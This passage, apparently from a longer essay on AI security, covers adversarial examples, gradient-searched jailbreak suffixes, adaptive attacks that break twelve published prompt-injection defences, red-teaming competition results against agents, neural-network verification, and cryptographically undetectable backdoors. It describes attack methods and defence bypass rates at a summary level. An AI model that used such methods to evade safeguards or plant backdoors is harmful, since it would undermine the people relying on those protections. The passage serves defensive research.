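Many researchers blamed these failures on the extremely nonlinear behaviour of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may move each of n inputs by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a negative weight and lower every input that has a positive one. Each change then lowers the score, and the total shift is

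ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs.

An image of 100 by 100 grey pixels gives a model 10,000 inputs. Suppose the average weight is 0.1 and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 3 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001 on average, but together they lower it by 10. If the model converts a score s into a probability using 1/(1 + e^-s), a score of 5 gives the correct class a probability of 99.3 per cent. The attack reduces the score to −5 and the probability to 0.7 per cent.

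Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel independently goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the expected shift is zero. The standard deviation is 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1, so the score usually stays between 4.9 and 5.1 and the probability barely changes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that the noise cancels the whole score of 5 is below one in 10^542. Testing with random noise would therefore almost certainly miss the failure, even though an attacker who knew the weights could cause it in one attempt.

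In this example, the worst shift is √n times the typical random one, which is 10 times for 100 inputs and 100 times for 10,000. Models with more inputs therefore have a larger gap between their responses to accidental changes and to attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A linear model that told 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6 per cent of ordinary images. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits. A deep network has no single fixed set of weights for its inputs, so they used the gradient at each image to choose the direction. A single step that way made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images.

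They then tried to repair the network. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, and two networks trained this way were wrong on 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of the altered images. Adversarial training, which adds freshly attacked images to the training data as the network changes, reduced the error rate under a simple attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4 per cent.

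Researchers still dispute the linear explanation. Many networks compute a function made of very many flat pieces, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The calculation is therefore exact for linear models but only a partial explanation for deep ones. Both sides of the dispute explain the failures without randomness, since both describe a fixed function.

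### From pixels to words

An attacker on a language model can't change a word by a tiny amount and has to add, remove or replace whole tokens, which makes it harder to search for a working attack. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues automated this search. Their program used the model's gradient to find promising changes to a suffix, a short and often meaningless string that gets the model to comply when added to the end of a harmful request.

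Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this search makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find a 20-token suffix. That is 256,000 queries, but there are about 10^94 possible suffixes, so the search relies on the gradient to choose which ones to try.

This attack does not require sampling. The attacker can measure the probability of a harmful answer and raise it until greedy decoding produces that answer.

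Language models are also sensitive to changes that nobody designed to cause harm, such as the paraphrases Joshi and colleagues tested. Hughes and colleagues found that random changes to letters and capitalisation could determine whether a request worked at temperature zero.

This erratic behaviour can hinder attackers. Nasr and colleagues write that small changes in wording can cause "large, unpredictable shifts in model behavior", which they give as one reason gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable. A gradient is useful only if the effect of a small step gives some idea of the effect of a whole new word. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

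A model's accidental sensitivity, which is how much it reacts to a typical change, can therefore differ from its vulnerability to attack, which depends on the worst change that someone can find. Training a model on thousands of random paraphrases might make it much steadier for ordinary users but barely improve the worst case, as happened with the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise.

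### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

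They used four types of attack. The first uses gradients to choose changes to the input. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write successful attacks. The third keeps the most successful attacks from each round and has a language model produce variations on them. In the fourth, more than 500 people wrote attacks in an online competition. The table gives the highest success rate reported for an automated attack on each defence.

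| Defence | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
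| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues point out that the rates are not comparable because they used each defence's own test. An attack on StruQ, for example, only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent carry out the attacker's task. The MELON figure is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76 per cent of the time.

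The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is more informative than the differences between defences. MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent of the standard fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks and more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

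Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to earlier experience with images. Training on a fixed collection of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks, so the attacker uses different ones. Only training that continually searches for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, regardless of the resources needed. A defence that increases those resources may still help an operator, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results show that a near-zero score on a fixed list is not evidence of security.

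Many of the successful attacks made substantial, meaningful changes to the input. Some presented the malicious task as a necessary step in the user's request, and others imitated official instructions to the model. An office worker might fall for a well-written version of either trick. Input sensitivity explains altered pixels and nonsense suffixes well, but it describes these attacks poorly. They fit David C's point about the missing boundary between instructions and data much better.

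### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger public competition to test agents from many companies, built on 13 leading models. In it, 464 people attacked the agents by planting text in emails, files, web pages and similar data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse the results and summarises them in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

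An attempt usually counted as successful if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate in an earlier competition, where more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded.

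A model can resist almost every attack attempt and still have many weaknesses. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in every scenario. The total number of successes also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

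The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some ways, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so attackers could not respond to what the agent did next.

Some attacks work on many models, which also counts against the idea that models are simply erratic. An attack that relied on accidental quirks in one network should rarely work on another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others, though attacks that had broken the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. One participant's template, with minimal changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attack that works across tasks and models is exploiting something the models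 share, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the weakness lies in how developers train models to follow instructions.

Attacks did not always work again when rerun on the model they had originally broken, though they worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Random sampling may be one reason, but in some scenarios another language model simulated the tools' results, and those would also vary.

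### What training has achieved

Developers have since considerably reduced the success rates of known attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives rates of 0.1 per cent for one attempt, 0.7 per cent for ten and 1.0 per cent for 15, using a newer collection of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models in Gray Swan's competitions. The two collections differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 33.6 to 0.7 per cent. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate for 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53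 per cent.

The same system card also reports a much less reassuring result from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table covers models that reason before they answer, with and without Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool call results for injected instructions.

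| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

On the coding scenarios in the fixed collection, 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time. Shade broke more than three quarters of its coding scenarios, although it had never trained against Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic warns that fixed collections "can provide a false sense of security", but also that Shade has advantages most attackers lack. A real attacker usually doesn't know the agent's exact task, and 200 attempts may attract attention.

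The successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios. If every attempt had independently had a 9.26 per cent chance of success, the probability of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would be about four in a billion, yet this happened in nine scenarios. Fable 5.1 seems very robust in some situations and easy to attack in others, and the average success rate doesn't show which.

The same model can get a different result when attacks are added to a benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September system card, which covers 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8 per cent. The new attacks probably explain most of the increase, though Anthropic had also changed the procedure so that an older model answered some requests.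 The Decoder also reports that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample from a larger set, the result would show only that the average success rate over that set is at most about 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks rarely succeeded when attackers wrote directly in the chat, but succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they reach an agent.

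Training has therefore made many attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but none of these results is a bound that holds for every x. Randomized smoothing and formal proofs of robustness can give such bounds for some networks, but only for limited changes to the input.

### A hash function is far more sensitive

A system can be extremely sensitive to its input and still support a security guarantee. Cryptographic hash functions are more sensitive than any language model, and the short codes they produce can reveal a change to an agent's records. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual computer encoding, but the hash function SHA-256 gives "hello" a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" a code that begins 185f8db3. The rest of the two codes differ just as much.

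This makes hashes useful for security. A software company can publish the hash of a program so that people can check their downloads against it. An attacker who wants to substitute a malicious program needs one with the same hash. Since SHA-256 produces 256-bit hashes, finding one by random guessing would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77.

The guarantee is conditional, because nobody has proved that no faster method exists. Cryptographers instead prove statements of the form "if no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, then no one can break this larger system". That condition proved false for MD5, an older function, in 2004, when researchers published pairs of different inputs with the same hash. MD5's output also changes completely when one bit of the input changes, so sensitivity doesn't ensure security either. People have reason to use SHA-256 because many have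 tried and failed to solve a precisely stated problem, and the known methods would take far more computation than any computer can do. Nasr and colleagues likewise distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defence that can be broken with a few days of computation on graphics processors.

The security rule for a hash requires the output to change whenever the file changes, so its designers want this sensitivity. The summary that Alice's email agent writes should also depend on what the email contains, and a different word in the email can harmlessly change the summary's wording. But no wording should cause the agent to send her account number to a stranger. An ordinary email program easily meets this requirement. Its display depends on every character of the message, but unless the program has a bug, nothing in the text can make it send a reply. For the language model, nobody has proved a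 useful limit on how far the email can influence which tool it chooses and what data it passes to that tool.

Removing input sensitivity would not by itself guarantee security. If a model always treated paraphrases alike and ignored stray characters, odd formatting and nonsense suffixes, many of today's attacks would stop working. But an attacker who found one persuasive email that caused a leak could reword it freely, and every version would work.

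## What can be proved about a network whose weights are all known?

Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute its output for any email. The weights define one fixed function, so in principle they also determine how far an email can influence the model's choice of tool. In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a statement about such a function holds for every input in a stated range. This has worked for some neural networks, most of them far smaller than a language model.

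A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the output. A program called a verifier looks for either a proof that the output meets the requirement for every input in the region, or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks it. The proof has the "for every x" form that a security guarantee needs, but it gives that guarantee only if the attacker cannot choose an x outside the region.

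*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that "clear of conflict" always appears when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Each network has 300 hidden units, whereas earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20.

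### Why a deterministic network is hard to check

These networks never sample, but they are hard to check because of their hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values before it and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If someone knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which standard methods handle easily. But n units can have up to 2^n combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

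A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the problem. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 3. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each unit separately. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The two units cannot both reach 2, because the first does so only when x2 = 1 and the second only when x2 = −1, but interval arithmetic does not track this shared dependence on x2.

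Splitting the problem by which units are active restores it.

| Active units | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| Only the first | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Only the second | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 2 in all four cases, which proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 1.5, the first case would have contained a counterexample, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2.

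Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing units to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues found that many units never had to be repaired or split.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve a large class of notoriously hard puzzles quickly. One such puzzle asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check this condition:

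1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Other units can check that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. A network can represent the whole list of conditions this way, so a verifier that searches for an input that satisfies all of them has to solve the puzzle. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. But it applies even to networks that always give the same output for the same input, so greedy decoding would not remove this difficulty from a language model.

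### Bounding first, splitting when necessary

Most current verifiers begin with bound propagation, which carries a range or set of possible values through the network layer by layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how this method handles a ReLU with input z. If z is never positive anywhere in the input region, the output is 0. If z is never negative, the output is z. If z could have either sign, the unit is unstable, and the verifier replaces the ReLU function with straight-line bounds. The result includes every output the network can produce, but may also include some it can't.

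For an unstable unit whose sum lies between l and u, the upper line is u × (z − l)/(u − l). In the example, l is −2 and u is 2 for both units, so ReLU(z) is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Because the lines are written in terms of the inputs, x2 cancels out and the bound improves from 4 to 3. That is just enough to prove the original requirement without splitting, but not enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

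Branch-and-bound handles such cases by splitting one unstable unit and calculating new bounds for each half. If the first unit is inactive, the bound on y falls to 2 and that half needs no more work. If it is active, the bound remains 3, so the verifier also splits the second unit and gets 2 in both cases. The proof therefore takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, stopping early can avoid a great many cases, but the number left to check may still grow exponentially if the bounds are loose.

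### How large a network can be checked?

An annual competition tests verifiers on standard problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combined bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, as they had in 2025. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results for five types of network.

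| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators with five inputs | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

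The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all of the verification problems for VGG-16. These problems concern limited changes to particular photographs, and some allow a change to only a single pixel. Each proof applies only to the photograph it was made for.

The vision transformers are more relevant to language models, which use the same basic design. A transformer's attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds are much less accurate for products than for a single ReLU. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and the requirement was that the answer stay the same when each pixel changed by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels. (The researchers who proposed these problems had removed the easiest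 ones, so the success rate would probably be higher for a random selection.)

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why it did so much better than the overall winner. The test is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers had removed problems with known counterexamples, and the judges rejected ten of ACT's answers to other problems. For these reasons, 123 is a safer estimate of how many of the 200 problems verifiers can prove.

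The networks in the competition most similar to a filter for an agent's email are the sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another deals with medical queries. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning, used a separate language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. It succeeded for 39 per cent of the boxes and found a counterexample in each of the others.

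These proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers. If an attacker finds a rewording that lands outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it. A counterexample may be less serious than it seems, because some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that correctly classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel would make the classifier wrong. For another classifier, which had to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

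The competition also shows why a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists. One set of 60 problems includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses such an attack, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### What has been proved about language models?

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers representing the prompt's tokens change slightly. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that the leading token would stay ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens. When they compared it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they certified this for 20 prompts.

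The changes they allowed were tiny, at most about 7 per cent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The region around each prompt therefore contains no other text, so an attacker who can only send text cannot make any of the changes the certificate covers.

The certificates are not complete proofs either. Zhang and colleagues approximate the effect of several layers at once. They estimate the resulting error by sampling points, then double the estimate for safety. They attacked their certificates and found no counterexample, but this evidence is only experimental. They also prove a looser bound on the error.

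In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, so they prove bounds on individual layers instead. They hope to combine these proofs by showing that every possible output of one layer lies within the region already checked for the next. So far the regions are too small, and at one layer of GPT-2 the region would have to be about five times larger.

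Better verifiers would not always produce a proof, because the network may not meet the requirement. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases. In those cases, a perfect verifier would return a counterexample to the claim that synonyms make no difference. Many of these changes are probably harmless, which is a reason to choose a requirement closer to security than "the next token stays the same".

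### How much does sampling add?

Suppose that a verifier could handle a full-sized language model. At the point where an agent is about to name a tool, let the score (or logit) of a safe token exceed the score of a bad token by m. In the temperature formula, leaving every token except these two out of the sum can only raise the bad token's probability, so

p_bad ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(m/T))

With m = 10 and T = 1, the bad token's probability is at most 4.5 × 10^-5. This limit falls to about 2 × 10^-9 at T = 0.5 and rises to 7 × 10^-3 at T = 2.

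Greedy decoding requires only a positive m, so switching off sampling changes one number in what the verifier must prove. For every input in the region, the safe token's score must be higher by more than 0, rather than by at least 10. The network, the region and the method of proof stay the same.

The size of m can still matter. If the smallest margin for any input is 4, greedy decoding never picks the bad token, but sampling at T = 1 could pick it with a probability of up to 1.8 per cent. An operator who has proved this margin can reduce the risk by lowering the temperature. At T = 0.2, the model still samples, but the limit falls to about two in a billion. Without a proven positive margin, the operator has no guarantee at either setting.

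A real agent would need a larger margin, because it has many chances to go wrong. If 1,000 tokens would be harmful at one step and each scores at least 10 less than the safe token, their combined probability could be as high as 4.3 per cent. Raising the margin by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, brings the limit back to 4.5 × 10^-5. The risk also grows with the number of steps. With one bad token at each of 1,000 steps and a margin of 10, the chance of picking at least one could be about 4.4 per cent.

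With greedy decoding, the probabilities do not accumulate, but the verifier still has to follow the whole output. Generating a 1,000-token reply means running the network 1,000 times. Two emails in the same region may also lead to different first tokens, and the verifier then has to follow both branches. Sampling adds more branches at each step, which makes this part of the problem harder.

### When rounding breaks a proof

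Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results. Suppose a network on the three-digit machine from the earlier example starts with 1,000, adds 4 twice and then subtracts 1,000. With real numbers the result is 8, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is at least 5. The machine outputs 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition.

Real networks use more digits, but an attacker can look for inputs where rounding changes the output. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found slightly altered images that fooled a network, even though a verifier had declared it robust to such changes. The verifier had ignored rounding errors, so some of its claims were false for the network as it ran on a computer.

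Rounding also causes disputes in the competition. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid in one program and invalid in another, because the two programs add numbers in different orders. Their solution is to run every claimed counterexample in a single reference program. This makes the judging repeatable, but they acknowledge that the result still depends on the software.

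A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. An operator can also require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. The same requirement applies to greedy decoding, because numerical nondeterminism can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

### There is no formula for "harmful"

Engineers could write the requirements for the aircraft networks as inequalities. For example, if the distance is below a set value and the course is within a set range, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score. An operator who wants to verify that an agent never does anything harmful has no such formula to give the verifier.

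Some useful requirements are easy to state. "The agent never calls the delete tool" is a rule about strings, and a verifier could in principle check it. A rule against harmful emails is harder to state, because whether an email is harmful depends on who asked for it and why, as in the case of the calendar assistant. A rule against sending any email is easy to state but would be useless for an email agent.

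Another neural network could be used to classify outputs as harmful. The competition's image generators are checked in a similar way. Each one draws a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks the two networks together and proves that the estimate is close to the request. The car in the picture could still be at the wrong distance, because the second network's estimate could be wrong.

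A text model combined with a judge of harmfulness would have the same weakness. The verifier might prove that the judge never flags the model's output, but the model could still produce harmful text that the judge misses. To verify the judge, the developer would need a specification of harm.

This gap is unrelated to sampling and also affects ordinary programs, whose developers can prove only that the code meets the specification they wrote. But programmers usually have a narrow task to specify, while people give language model agents tasks that nobody has managed to write down as rules.

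### Visible weights that explain little

People can prove things about a network without understanding how it works, which publishing its weights does not reveal. The aircraft networks remained incomprehensible to people after Katz and colleagues had verified them. Their verifier only had to rule out every way the networks could behave badly, which it could do without explaining why they behave well. A language model's computation is far too large for current verifiers, but understanding how the model works might provide a shortcut.

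Researchers have tried to gain such an understanding by training extra networks to reproduce what one layer of the model computes, using a small number of active features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features related to that meaning of "culture". After one word was replaced with a synonym, the strongest features related to workplace culture instead. A safety auditor who relied on the labels would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

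They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change. For one of the stand-ins for GPT-2, the most damaging single-word substitutions they found left about 11 of the 20 in place on average, and rewriting the whole sentence left about 5. Other models' stand-ins were often more stable. Some of the variation may be accurate, because the model itself can respond differently to new wording. But a list of features that changes this much is a weak basis for a claim about every phrasing of a request.

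### Backdoors that nobody can find

If standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, some networks also have dangerous behaviour that no feasible inspection can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a network for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the network, a secret way to change its answer. Customers who pay the company learn how to alter a few insignificant digits of their application so that the bank approves it. The network is otherwise accurate, and the bank finds nothing wrong when testing it.

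One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether some unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find any difference between the two classifiers. Watching other people use the backdoor does not help, because each new input needs its own signature. But an inspector who has the weights might notice the signature check.

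Another construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data, but only in certain simple networks. In the main example, the first layer consists of cosines of random combinations of the inputs, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The malicious company picks combinations that look random but share a hidden pattern. A small change to the input in one secret direction shifts every cosine by half a wave, which flips the cosines' signs and reverses the classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling this network from an honest one is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They give a similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLU units, based on a different assumption about hidden patterns in random data.

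Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, and someone finds a way to plant such a backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier has a harmful alteration, so a correct verifier cannot certify it as robust. If no efficient program can distinguish the honest classifiers from the backdoored ones, then a correct and efficient verifier must also reject nearly all of the honest ones, even though they are robust and it can inspect their weights.

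The result doesn't contradict the successful proofs in the competition, because it applies only to training methods that allow undetectable backdoors. A verifier that can certify a network can thereby distinguish it from a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not show that ordinary language model training is vulnerable in this way. The company in their example controls the random numbers used in training, but an attacker who only sends an email has no such control.

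The finished classifiers are deterministic, so their backdoors do not result from random output. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input as a defence, as in randomized smoothing. This works if the operator knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise may be able to prepare for it.

In 2025, Goldwasser and other researchers got around some of these limits by showing that an operator can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if the correct answers are close to a linear function, the operator can query the network at random points and calculate the answer for the real input from the results, so the attacker's altered input never reaches the network.

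Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it. Such an attacker therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded with a simple secret trigger and failed with a cryptographically hard one.

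The defender in this argument needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which may be hard to get. The argument also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 constructions. Kaneko points out that random decoding does not change the conclusion, because a defender who controls the model can reproduce any random numbers the attacker relies on.

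### Opaque parts in systems with guarantees

A system can have a guarantee even if it contains a network that nobody understands. The proof behind randomized smoothing, for example, holds for any classifier. Similarly, a language model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a much smaller program can then check every step. If the checker is correct, it accepts only valid proofs, however the model produced them.

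Vibecheck, which finished second in the verification competition, is a verifier that its developers produced in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When it reports a counterexample, the judges can check it by running the network on that input, so they don't need to trust Vibecheck or the model that wrote it. They have no comparable check when it reports that no counterexample exists. The judges recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, another leading tool. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

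Enclosing an opaque model in this way works only if the surrounding program can recognise a bad result, so someone still has to specify what counts as harm. Making the model transparent would not remove that need. If researchers could read a model's weights as easily as a short program, they could find out whether it obeys instructions in email, but they might find that it does. Any stranger could control an agent that ran on the single written rule "carry out every instruction you read", even though the agent would be completely transparent.

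## Does an unlimited range of inputs rule out guarantees?

A stranger can send an agent any text, so a guarantee has to cover an enormous number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that also reads a 2,000-token web page could receive any of 10^15,000 inputs, and its memory and other tool results add more.

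A company that tested a billion of the 1,000-token prompts would cover one in 10^4,991 of them. Random tests can still put an upper bound on the average failure rate, but an attacker needs only one prompt that fails, and even a failure rate of one in a billion would leave 10^4,991 of them.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a simple lower bound on the average loss from attacks. If attackers account for a share a of all uses, get a forbidden output past the filter with probability s, and cause a loss of at least L each time they succeed, the average loss per use is at least a × s × L. For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success causes a $10,000 loss, the average loss is at least $5 per use, even if the filter makes almost no mistakes on ordinary text.

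### Proofs that cover every string

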